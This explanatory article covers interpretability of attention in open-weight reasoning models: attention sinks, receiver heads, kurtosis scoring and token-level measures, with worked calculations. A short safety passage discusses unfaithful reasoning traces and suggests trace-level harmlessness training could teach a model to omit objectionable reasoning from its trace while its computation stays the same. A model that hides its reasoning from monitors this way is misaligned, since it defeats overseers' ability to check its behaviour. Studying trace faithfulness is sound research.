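# Interpreting attention patterns in open-weight reasoning language models

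## Attention, reasoning traces and open-weight models

A reasoning language model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it, so researchers can record how strongly each word the model writes draws on each earlier word. These records are attention patterns, and interpreting them means finding out which connections matter to the answer. Much of the difficulty is deciding what to measure, because a trace often runs to thousands of words and a model contains hundreds or thousands of units that each produce their own pattern.

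### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one. The new token is added to the text, and the computation runs again. Most current language models use some version of the transformer, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation.

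In a transformer, each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the token's original vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's residual stream into scores for each possible next token.

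The attention part of a layer consists of heads that work in parallel. Each head reads from the residual stream of some tokens and writes to the residual stream of another. The original transformer had eight heads per layer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a much-studied reasoning model, has 40 in each of its 48 layers, or 1,920 in total.

### The attention formula

From each token's residual stream a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. Roughly, the query encodes what sort of earlier material bears on this token, the key encodes what sort of material this token is, and the value is what the head will copy from it. To score an earlier token, the head multiplies the current token's query by that token's key, entry by entry, and sums the products. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into tables Q, K and V, the whole operation is

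$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here d_k is the number of entries in a query or key vector. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a workable range. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, so longer vectors tend to give larger scores before scaling. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients are nearly zero.

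The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. For example, if the third token has scaled scores of 2 for the first token, 1 for the second and 0 for itself, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These total 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three values were the single numbers 10, 20 and 30, the head's result would be 0.67 × 10 + 0.24 × 20 + 0.09 × 30, or about 14.2.

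Those three weights form one row of the head's attention pattern. The fourth token's row has four weights and the fifth token's has five, so the pattern is a triangle. Later tokens get zero weight because a mask sets their scores to minus infinity, and the exponential of minus infinity is zero.

Elhage and colleagues separate two functions of an attention head. The queries and keys determine which tokens it reads from, while other parameters determine what it copies and how it writes that to the residual stream. A weight of 0.67 therefore shows where the head is reading, but not what it copies. By the upper layers, the residual stream at a token also holds information that earlier heads moved there from other tokens, so a head that attends to a full stop may be reading information about the whole sentence before it. Elhage and colleagues studied toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward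 parts, but their description of a single head also applies to large models.

### Attention sinks

The weights in a row must sum to one even when no earlier token is useful to the head, so the spare weight usually goes to the first token. A token that receives much attention while contributing little information is called an attention sink. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), heads throughout a model give the first token a disproportionate share, sometimes 20 to 50 per cent of all attention, even when it is an empty marker for the start of the text.

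The mask partly explains why the first token gets this role, because every later token can attend to it, while it can attend only to itself. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) adds that later tokens blend the values of their predecessors, which reduces the variance of the result. The first token blends nothing, so it stands out. The evidence comes from Llama-2-7B, where the sink consistently appears at layer 2. With sequences of random tokens, which rule out any effect of a fixed start marker, the first position still had far higher variance than the rest just after the first layer's attention step.

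*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) reviews the finding that a sink can absorb attention without disturbing the result because its value vector is small. In the worked row, a first token with a value of 0 instead of 10 would still take two thirds of the weight but add nothing. Sink strength varies between heads. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, *Surgery* (2026) reports a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 and a weak one in the first head of layer 1, and notes that a sink can in principle sit anywhere in the text. Researchers disagree about whether sinks are idle. *BOS Summary* (2026), which concerns models that take images as well as text, cites recent work arguing that the sink carries global information that shapes the output. Either way, a raw average of attention will tend to rank the opening token first, so a useful measure has to exclude it or correct for it.

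### The cost of recording attention

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, collected 20 traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on hard mathematics problems. The average trace had 4,208 tokens in 144 sentences. With causal attention, each head computes 4,208 × 4,209 / 2 attention weights for a trace of that length, or about 8.9 million. The model's 1,920 heads together compute about 17 billion. At two bytes each, these weights take up 34 gigabytes, more than the model's parameters.

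Nobody can inspect 17 billion attention weights, so every study works from summaries. Averaging the weights between each pair of sentences cuts a head's table to about 10,000 entries, but that still leaves about 20 million across the model. To reduce the data further, researchers have to choose among heads, for instance by looking for receiver heads, whose attention to distant earlier sentences is concentrated on a few of them. Each step loses information. For example, a head that attends mainly to one digit in a long sentence will look unremarkable once its weights are averaged over the sentence.

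Another difficulty is that the software normally used to run these models never stores the attention weights. Standard attention code writes the full table of scores to the main memory of the graphics processor (GPU), reads it back for the softmax, writes out the weights and reads them again to combine the values. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) eliminated this traffic. Its algorithm loads queries, keys and values in small blocks into the fast memory on the chip and computes the softmax block by block. In the worked row, it might first process the scores 2 and 1 and hold a running total of 10.11, then add the score 0, which raises the total to 11.11, and rescale the partial result. The output is exact, and the full table never reaches main memory. In a test on GPT-2 medium, memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, although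 the algorithm did slightly more arithmetic. Memory use now grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that computation still grows with the square of the length.

A researcher who wants the attention pattern must therefore recompute it with the basic code. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, the documentation of a standard model library, describes this code as the version that holds the full matrix in memory. Because the mask prevents any token's computation from depending on later tokens, one pass over the finished trace reproduces the attention weights of the original token-by-token generation, apart from rounding. The researcher can generate the trace with fast code, run the saved text through the basic code, and reduce each layer's tables to a summary before moving to the next. Computing a different summary later requires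 repeating the pass.

### Two routes to a reasoning model

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, write their reasoning between a pair of markers. The final answer follows the closing marker and, for a mathematics problem, usually restates the solution neatly. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found that R1's traces follow a consistent pattern. The model states the problem, breaks it down and reaches an interim solution. It then reconsiders its approach, often several times and often without trying anything new, before it answers.

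One way to train a reasoning model is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can verify, and training makes successful attempts more probable. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason this way alone. R1-Zero was rewarded for correct answers, with a rule comparing its boxed answers to mathematics problems with the known solutions and test cases checking its code. It received a second reward, of equal weight, for putting its working between the required markers.

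The training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the model writes a group of responses, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and each response i receives a reward r_i. Its advantage A_i is its standing within the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so a correct response has an advantage of about 1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct responses and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. A clipping rule limits how much a single update gains from shifting those probabilities, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. GRPO uses the group average in place of the second network, similar in size to the model, that the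 older method, PPO, needs to estimate how well a response is going. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and its responses grew much longer.

The other route is distillation, in which a developer trains a student model on the output of a teacher model. In the older sense of the word, the student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities. If the teacher gave "wait" a probability of 0.6 and "so" 0.3 at some point in a trace, the student learns both figures. For reasoning models, distillation usually means ordinary fine-tuning on text generated by the teacher. In the same example, the text records only that the next token was "wait". This second method requires only the teacher's text, and "distillation" refers to it from here on unless otherwise specified. Neither method's training data includes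 where the teacher's heads attended, so the student forms its attention patterns from its own starting parameters.

DeepSeek compared reinforcement learning with distillation on Qwen2.5-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model scored 47.0 per cent on the AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and 72.6 per cent after distillation. To train R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base on thousands of example traces, applied reinforcement learning with GRPO, and used the resulting model to generate a much larger set of training text. It then fine-tuned the original V3-Base on the new set and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

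### The DeepSeek-R1 distilled models

DeepSeek trained six smaller models on the same large set of text, and most studies of attention in reasoning traces use at least one of them. R1 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token, and DeepSeek's instructions are for running it on 16 high-end GPUs, whereas a model with 14 billion parameters fits on one. Bogdan and colleagues used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for their main analyses, and *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) used that model and the smaller of the two Llama models.

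| Distilled model | Base model | AIME 2024, average accuracy of one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0% |

The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, and Llama is Meta's family of models. The training set had about 800,000 examples, with an average length of 5,355 tokens. About 600,000 were reasoning traces, mostly on mathematics and code, that DeepSeek sampled from an intermediate version of R1 and kept only if the answer was correct. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing and translation, and came partly from the training data of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model without long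 traces. DeepSeek trained each student on the full set two or three times. *DeepSeek-R1* states that the students were not then trained with reinforcement learning, although it could have improved them substantially.

A model's base model and teacher affect what a comparison between these models can establish. The two smallest Qwen students started from versions that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, and the two larger ones from general versions, so a difference between the 7B and 14B models may not be due to size. The 70B Llama had already learned to follow instructions before DeepSeek trained it. All six students learned from the same traces, so if a Qwen student and a Llama student share an attention pattern, their common teacher is one possible reason.

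### What open weights permit

A closed model's interface returns only text, and sometimes not all of it. OpenAI hid the reasoning traces of o1, the first prominent reasoning model, which Marjanović and colleagues say held back outside study until R1 was released with visible traces and open weights. Visible traces are enough for studying what a model writes. With the weights, researchers can also record the residual stream and attention patterns at every layer, and can change the computation, for example by switching off a head or blocking later tokens from attending to a chosen sentence. They can also run the base model on the same text to see which patterns existed before any reasoning training.

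This access matters for safety because, as Bogdan and colleagues note, current evaluations of whether a model behaves as intended often involve reading its trace. Earlier work had shown that the trace may not faithfully reflect the computation behind the answer. Other studies they cite found that many sentences in a chain of reasoning can be deleted or rewritten with little effect on accuracy.

R1's training gives some reason for the same doubt. The accuracy reward depends only on the final answer, not on whether the working led to it. DeepSeek also made the traces easier for people to read by discarding examples that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs. It rewarded consistent use of one language too, although this slightly reduced performance. In the last round of training, a separate model scored the whole response, including the trace, for harmlessness. In principle, this could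 teach a model to leave objectionable passages out of its trace without much change to the underlying computation.

Suppose a reasoning trace contains a sentence rejecting a dishonest shortcut. A monitor with only the text cannot check whether that sentence influenced the final answer. A researcher with the weights can check whether the answer attends to the sentence, and whether the answer changes when all later tokens are blocked from attending to it. If the answer stays the same, the sentence may have had no influence, or another sentence in the trace may have made it redundant.

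## Attention heads that return to a few sentences

A reasoning trace can contain well over a hundred sentences, and some matter more to the outcome than others. Bogdan and colleagues devised several methods for finding the important ones, including one based on attention. They hypothesized that later sentences attend heavily to important earlier ones, and that particular heads account for much of this attention. They looked for these heads, which they named receiver heads, and ranked the sentences in each trace by how much attention they receive through them. Because this method uses only attention weights, it cannot show by itself that a highly ranked sentence influenced the outcome. To measure influence directly, they used resampling, attention suppression and head ablation.

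### A trace that corrects itself

One of their problems is to find how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, which suggests 20 for five digits, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero isn't counted.

R1-Distill-Qwen-14B falls into the trap, then corrects its answer. With the sentences of its trace numbered from 0, it reaches 20 bits in sentence 8. In sentence 13 it proposes converting the number to decimal as a check, and in sentence 32 it gets 419,430. Since that lies between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288), the model arrives at 19 bits in sentence 41. It then notes the conflict, repeats the arithmetic, and in sentence 66 suggests leading zeros as the cause. After sentence 73, every continuation that the researchers sampled ended in the right answer. The method has to find the turning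 points in these 74 sentences without using their meaning.

### From token weights to a list of scores

The researcher first splits the trace into sentences, then averages each head's attention weights for each pair of sentences. The averages form a matrix whose rows are the sentences that attend and whose columns are the sentences that receive attention. For example, if sentence 46 has 9 tokens and sentence 32 has 20, the entry in row 46, column 32 is the mean of the 180 weights from the tokens of sentence 46 to those of sentence 32. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so every entry above the diagonal is zero.

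The next step is to take the mean of each column below the diagonal, leaving out pairs fewer than four sentences apart so that the result reflects distant connections. If A_ij is the entry in row i and column j, the score of sentence j is

$$v_j=\frac{1}{|D_j|}\sum_{i\in D_j}A_{ij},\qquad D_j=\{i: i\ge j+4\}$$

where |D_j| is the number of later sentences that count. For sentence 20 of the base-16 trace, with the trace cut off at sentence 73, the mean covers rows 24 to 73, which makes 50 entries. Bogdan and colleagues call v_j a vertical attention score. In a picture of the matrix, a sentence that many later ones attend to appears as a vertical stripe.

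Averaging over pairs of tokens gives short sentences higher scores than long ones for the same amount of attention. Suppose every token of a later sentence puts 0.3 of its attention on the full stop of an earlier sentence and none on that sentence's other tokens. The entry in the matrix is 0.05 if the earlier sentence has 6 tokens and 0.01 if it has 30. This favours remarks such as "Let me check that", which are usually shorter than lines of arithmetic.

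### Kurtosis by hand

Each head now has a list of scores, one per sentence. Some lists are nearly flat. Others, such as that of head 6 in layer 36, have a few tall spikes. Bogdan and colleagues measure the difference with kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance:

$$\text{kurtosis}=\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (v_j-\bar v)^4}{\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (v_j-\bar v)^2\right]^2}$$

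If nine sentences have a score of 0.01 and a tenth has a score of 0.11, the mean is 0.02, so nine deviations are −0.01 and one is 0.09. The squared deviations are 0.0001 for each of the nine and 0.0081 for the tenth. They add up to 0.009, so the variance is 0.0009. The fourth powers are 0.00000001 for each of the nine and 0.00006561 for the tenth, with an average of 0.00000657. Dividing that average by the square of the variance, 0.00000081, gives a kurtosis of about 8.1. Nearly all of this comes from the one high score, because a fourth power magnifies large deviations far more than small ones. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Some researchers subtract that 3 and call the result excess kurtosis, which here would be 5.1.

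The head's final score is its kurtosis averaged over all the traces, and the heads with the highest scores are the receiver heads. There is no natural cut-off. Bogdan and colleagues use the top 16 heads for some analyses, the top 32 for the base-16 problem and the top 64 for others.

Kurtosis depends only on the shape of the list, not on the size of the scores. Nine scores of 0.0001 and one of 0.0011 also give 8.1, so a head that spends almost all its attention on the attention sink can still qualify as a receiver head because of how it distributes the rest. This matters less at the next stage, because a sentence's receiver-head score is the plain average of its vertical attention scores over the chosen heads, and a head with tiny weights adds little to that average.

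### A ceiling that rises with length

In the worked example the height of the spike made no difference. Whenever one sentence among n stands above the rest and the rest are equal, the kurtosis is

$$n-2+\frac{1}{n-1}$$

For ten sentences this is 8 + 1/9, the same 8.1. No list of n numbers can have a higher kurtosis, so a longer trace permits higher scores. Statisticians have known about such limits for decades, but Cox (2010) remarks in *Speaking Stata*, a tutorial review, that people keep rediscovering them and that they remain poorly known. Cox also points out that the limits bias estimates made from samples.

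Real heads attend to several sentences, and their kurtosis also depends on length. If k of the n sentences share one high score and the rest share one low score, the kurtosis is n²/(k(n − k)) − 3. The table gives the kurtosis for a head with one peak and for a head with five.

| Sentences with a score | Kurtosis with one peak | Kurtosis with five equal peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48.0 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 98.0 | 18.1 |
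| 150 | 148.0 | 28.0 |

A head that returns to five sentences thus scores more than three times as high in a trace of 150 sentences as in one of 50, even though its behavior is the same. The score does not increase if the number of peaks grows in proportion to the trace length. Ten peaks in 100 sentences give a score of 8.1, the same as five in 50. A simple division therefore cannot correct for length unless we know how many sentences a head would pick out in a longer trace.

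None of this affects the ranking of heads within one model, because all its heads are scored on the same traces, but it matters when comparing models that each generate their own. Reasoning models generate much longer traces than ordinary ones, so they would tend to show higher kurtosis even if their heads behaved identically. *Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models* (2026) compares Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model, with Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT, a non-reasoning model, on 100 solutions to school arithmetic problems. Qwen had the higher kurtosis threshold, but the write-up acknowledges that trace length was not matched and could explain some of the difference, and that how the text is split into sentences also affects the result.

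The same comparison defined receiver heads as those that scored above the 99th percentile for their own model. This definition guarantees that about 1 per cent of heads qualify in each model, here 12 of Qwen's 1,152 and 3 of Gemma's 272. The heads' locations are more informative, because the same threshold applies to every layer within a model. Qwen's receiver heads were in the second half of the network, while Gemma's were mostly in early layers. Bogdan and colleagues avoided the length problem in their own comparison with a base model by running both models on the same traces.

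### How stable the heads are

Bogdan and colleagues ran R1-Distill-Qwen-14B ten times on each of 1,000 questions from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. They chose 10 hard questions that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and generated one correct and one incorrect trace for each. They analysed sentences only up to the point where more than 98 per cent of sampled continuations give the same answer. Few sentences could change the outcome on a problem that the model always solves, so this selection makes important sentences easier to find. It also leaves out the easy problems that make up much of a model's ordinary work.

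If some heads are consistently receiver heads, they should have high kurtosis on different problems. The researchers divided the problems into two halves, computed each head's kurtosis in each half, and found a correlation of 0.67 across heads. Correcting for the halved data with the Spearman–Brown formula gives an estimated reliability of about 0.80 for the full set, which is good for ten problems. Heads with high kurtosis were more common in late layers.

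However, reliability does not show what the heads respond to. A head that always attended to the opening sentences, whatever they contained, would be perfectly consistent across problems and would still count as a receiver head.

For each trace, Bogdan and colleagues took the 16 heads with the highest kurtosis and correlated the sentence scores of each pair. The mean correlation was 0.60. If two heads each had a single spike, their correlation would be 1 when the spikes fell on the same sentence and about zero when they did not, so a mean of 0.60 suggests that the heads often, but not always, give high scores to the same sentences. The researchers take this as a sign that some sentences are important and that the heads converge on them.

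Heads chosen at random for comparison correlated at 0.45, which weakens that reading. Most of the agreement among receiver heads would therefore appear among any heads, so something other than a specialised role must produce it. For example, some sentences may attract attention from nearly every head, or all heads may favour certain positions in the trace.

### Eight kinds of sentence

Bogdan and colleagues sorted the sentences into eight types to find out which kinds receive the attention, adapting a scheme from the earlier work on steering vectors. The examples in the table come from the base-16 trace, except the last, which is their own illustration because the printed part of the trace stops before a final answer.

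| Type | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | Restates or interprets the problem | "Okay, so I have this problem …" |
| Plan generation | Proposes or chooses the next step | "Let me compute each term" |
| Fact retrieval | Recalls a fact, formula or detail without calculating | "Each digit represents a power of 16." |
| Active computation | Calculates or manipulates symbols | "So, 6×65536=393216" |
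| Uncertainty management | Expresses doubt, reconsiders or backtracks | "There's a discrepancy here." |
| Result consolidation | Gathers or summarises intermediate results | "That's five digits in total." |
| Self-checking | Verifies an earlier step | "Wait, let me check my calculations again." |
| Final answer emission | States the answer | "Therefore, the answer is …" |

Computation was the largest group, with 32.7 per cent of sentences. Fact retrieval made up 20.1 per cent, planning 15.5 per cent and uncertainty management 14.0 per cent. Problem setup accounted for only 2.4 per cent and final answers for 0.7 per cent.

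OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned the labels, and some of those in the base-16 trace are debatable. It labeled sentence 12, which raises a doubt about the 20 bits and proposes converting the number, as uncertainty management, though planning would fit as well. It labeled sentence 66, which offers leading zeros as an explanation, as planning. Only sentence 46 has the self-checking label, while the nine lines of arithmetic that carry out the check count as computation. A simple classifier predicted the types fairly well from the residual stream of the last layer, scoring 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect and all types count equally. This suggests that the types correspond to something inside the model, although the classifier may have relied on telltale words such as "wait".

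The top 16 receiver heads attended most to planning, uncertainty-management and self-checking sentences, and very little to computation. Bogdan and colleagues conclude that traces have a high-level structure in which the first three kinds of sentence start pieces of work, and the calculations that follow carry out that work without much effect on the overall course.

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) later applied the same method to a related model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and at first sight found the opposite. They planned to delete the most influential sentences from reasoning traces to make the traces less useful for training rival models. They took 50 correct traces on MATH and 50 on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, and marked the ten sentences in each trace that received the most attention through receiver heads. Computation was the most common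 type among these sentences.

The two findings are compatible, because one concerns the average sentence of each type and the other concerns how many sentences of each type rank near the top. Computation sentences are so numerous that they can fill many of the top places even if a typical one receives little attention. The labelling also raised their number, because Hartman and colleagues assigned types by keywords, such as "alternatively" for planning, and put every sentence without a keyword under computation. The safer conclusion is that a planning sentence is more likely than a calculation to rank high, though a high-ranking sentence may well be a calculation.

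### The stages of the base-16 trace

Bogdan and colleagues used the 32 strongest receiver heads to divide the base-16 trace into stages. Sentences 20, 34, 42, 46, 59 and 64 are among those with high scores, and each starts a new piece of work.

Sentences 13 to 19 set up the formula for converting the number to decimal. The calculation starts at sentence 20, "Let me compute each term", and ends at sentence 33 with 419,430. Sentence 34 gives the formula for the number of bits, and by sentence 41 the model has an answer of 19. Sentence 42 returns to the earlier figure of 20, and the next three sentences note the conflict. Sentence 46 starts a second pass through the decimal conversion. Sentence 59, "That seems correct", ends that pass, and the model then checks the powers of two. Sentence 64 returns to the four-bits-per-digit rule, and sentence 66 introduces the idea of leading zeros.

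One of the six sentences is planning, two are uncertainty management and one is self-checking, in line with the averages. The other two are a recalled formula and a summary. None of the six is a computation, although 24 of the trace's 74 sentences are. Six sentences picked at random would include no computations a little under 10 per cent of the time, so this single trace is only mild evidence.

The division also leaves out the importance of sentence 13, where the model decides to convert to decimal. In the resampling test, this sentence had a greater effect on the final answer than any other in the trace. Bogdan and colleagues emphasise it for that reason, and use the receiver heads mainly to mark the boundaries of the work that follows from it. Attention identifies sentences that the model returns to later, but a decision can determine the course of a trace without the model needing to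 attend to it again.

The stages make sense, but they rest on the researchers' own reading of a plot beside a transcript. A careful reader with only the text would put most of the boundaries in the same places, helped by openings such as "Now, to find out" and "But wait". That agreement is reassuring about the heads, but it also means that this trace gives little idea of what they could reveal beyond the text. The stages also simplify the transcript. The model mentions leading zeros in sentence 66, but it goes back to 20 bits in sentence 68, and which answer is correct is still an open question in sentence 71.

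### Position in the trace

Bogdan and colleagues describe two ways a sentence's position affects its score. The first is dilution. A token's attention weights must sum to one, so the more text comes before it, the more sentences share its attention. Bogdan and colleagues illustrate this with a trace that might contain two broadcasting sentences, meaning ones that many later sentences attend to, by sentence 20. Each could receive half the attention of the next few sentences. By sentence 100 there might be ten, each receiving a tenth. Dilution lowers the scores of late sentences because, unlike early ones, they never have a period when they share attention with only a few others.

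The effect is large enough to matter. In a trace of 144 sentences of equal length, a head that spread its attention evenly over everything written so far would give sentence 10 a score about 2.2 times as high as that of sentence 100. The head's kurtosis would be between 4 and 5, higher than that of a normal distribution, even though its attention does not depend on content.

The second effect, proximity, works in the opposite direction. Sentences attend more to recent text than to distant text. In a trace of 120 sentences, sentence 100 is at most 19 sentences away from any later one, while sentence 20 can be 99 away. Late sentences therefore score higher because they are closer, on average, to the sentences that attend to them. Leaving out the nearest pairs removes only the strongest part of this effect.

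*Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, a five-day training project by JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz, measured the average attention to each sentence when models gave verdicts in invented court cases. Recent sentences received the most attention, whether or not they affected the verdict. Most of the sentences that did affect it received less attention than average, and the correlation between attention and influence was only 0.23. The sample was small, and these were plain averages, without the selection of heads that is central to the receiver-head method. The results still show a preference for recent sentences that this selection has to overcome.

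Bogdan and colleagues see no reason why dilution and proximity should cancel out. They report that exploratory checks found no evidence that either effect invalidates a finding, so they made no correction beyond skipping the nearest sentences. They give no figures from those checks, so readers have to take this largely on trust.

The reply is more convincing for some findings than for others. Both effects change gradually along a trace. Sentences 46 and 50 of the base-16 trace have almost the same amount of text before and after them, so position cannot explain why one has a sharp peak and the other a low score. The division into stages depends on such peaks, so it is fairly safe.

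Position can distort comparisons between types of sentence more, because the types tend to occur in different places. Problem setup comes near the beginning and self-checking mostly in the second half. If proximity has the stronger effect, self-checking sentences score high partly because they come late. If dilution is stronger, their late position lowers their scores, and the true difference is larger than the reported one. Comparing each sentence only with others at a similar point in the trace would settle the question. Position could also inflate the 0.60 agreement among receiver heads, since two heads subject to the same gradual trends will correlate even if they respond to nothing in the text. This may explain much of why random heads reach 0.45.

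Hartman and colleagues partly corrected for this. Before computing a head's kurtosis, they averaged the sentence scores of all heads on the same trace and subtracted this average from the head's own scores. This removes effects common to all heads, including any shared effect of a sentence's position. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the median head then had a kurtosis of 7.5, while the top 5 per cent of heads were above 23.2. Trends common to all heads therefore cannot explain why a minority had much higher kurtosis than the rest.

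Subtracting the shared profile creates a new problem because kurtosis does not depend on sign or scale. A head that barely attends to the trace is left with roughly the negative of that profile, which has the same kurtosis as the profile itself. If the profile has a few sharp peaks, such a head could be mistaken for a receiver head. The subtraction also removes any focus on important sentences that all the heads share, along with the effects of position.

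Hartman and colleagues used the correction only to choose the heads. They ranked the sentences by the uncorrected attention from those heads, so dilution and proximity still influence the ranking. One of their measurements suggests how much. They gave 128 traces by the 7B model to Llama-3.2-3B, a small general-purpose model that had not been trained on such traces, and ranked the sentences using each model's own receiver heads. On MATH, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.70, but on average they shared only about two and a half of their top five sentences. Gradual trends in position would produce this combination, since they order the whole trace in roughly the same way for any model but let the highest peaks vary. However, both models also received the same text, and some sentences may attract attention from any language model. Comparing the two rankings with one based on position alone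 would help distinguish these explanations.

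## Token-level measures of attention in a reasoning trace

Receiver-head scores rank whole sentences, so they cannot show which word in a sentence attracts attention or how far back the model attends at each word. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (Li, Dong et al., 2025) measured both for single tokens. The study prompted Qwen3-4B-Base, which Alibaba had pretrained but not yet fine-tuned, to solve school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset step by step.

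### Local and global heads

The first step is to sort the heads by how far back they attend. If A_ts is the weight that token t gives to an earlier token s, a head's mean look-back distance is

$$d=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t\in R}\sum_{s\le t}A_{ts}\,(t-s)$$

where R is the set of tokens in the response. The 30 per cent of heads with the shortest distances form the local group, and the 30 per cent with the longest form the global group. Each group has about 345 heads. Averaging the attention patterns within each group leaves two tables, one local and one global.

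The formula counts attention to every earlier token, including the attention sink. At the 300th token, a head that splits its attention equally between the first token and the previous one has a look-back distance of 150, although the half on the first token may retrieve nothing. The global group probably includes many such heads, along with heads that retrieve information from distant text.

### Two scores for each token

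Windowed average attention distance (WAAD) measures how far back the local heads attend from a given token:

$$\text{WAAD}_t=\sum_{s\le t}\bar A^{\,\text{loc}}_{ts}\,\min(t-s,\,W)$$

The window W caps each distance, so a little attention to very distant text cannot dominate the score. Li and colleagues set W to 10.

Future attention influence (FAI) is the average attention that a token receives from later tokens through the global heads:

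$$\text{FAI}_s=\frac{1}{|T_s|}\sum_{t\in T_s}\bar A^{\,\text{glob}}_{ts}$$

T_s is the set of later tokens included in the score. In their analysis, Li and colleagues extended T_s to the end of the response. When they used the score in training, they included only tokens 10 to 100 places later.

The table works through an invented response of five tokens, with W set to 2 and all later tokens counted.

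| Token | Local weights on tokens 1, 2, … | WAAD | Global weights on tokens 1, 2, … | FAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | none |

For token 3, WAAD is 0.7 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.5. For token 5, the cap reduces the distances of 4 and 3 to 2, which lowers WAAD from 1.3 to 1.0. The FAI of token 3 is 0.55, the mean of the 0.6 it receives from token 4 and the 0.5 from token 5. Token 3 scores highest on both measures.

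### The preplan-and-anchor pattern

WAAD follows a sawtooth pattern over the course of a response. It is low within a stock phrase such as "by the way", where each token attends mostly to its neighbours. It rises at the start of a new phrase, where the local heads attend further back, and then drops again. FAI is high at a small number of tokens, which Li and colleagues call anchors and which are often intermediate results or definitions. They describe a two-part pattern in which the model first attends to earlier text to write an introductory token (the preplan), then writes an anchor at the same position or just after it.

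On 70 problems, 52.5 per cent of FAI peaks coincided with a WAAD peak or immediately followed one. Shuffling the peak positions gave 36.9 per cent, so the link is stronger than chance but loose. The model's next-token predictions also tended to be less certain at WAAD peaks. Their average entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out, was 0.36 at those peaks and 0.24 over all tokens.

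The word "preplan" needs some care because a transformer computes token t's row of attention weights only after token t is in the text, and uses the result to choose token t + 1. As WAAD is defined, a peak at an introductory token comes too late to have helped choose that token, though it could have helped choose an anchor that follows.

Li and colleagues also compared their anchors with the tokens that receiver heads attend to. About 61 per cent of the receiver-head peaks coincided with FAI peaks, against 22 per cent expected by chance. They take this as mutual support for the two methods, but the methods are not independent, since heads that concentrate on distant text could easily belong to both groups. Both methods may also be detecting punctuation, since commas, full stops and line breaks consistently attracted high attention across layers.

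### Changing a single token

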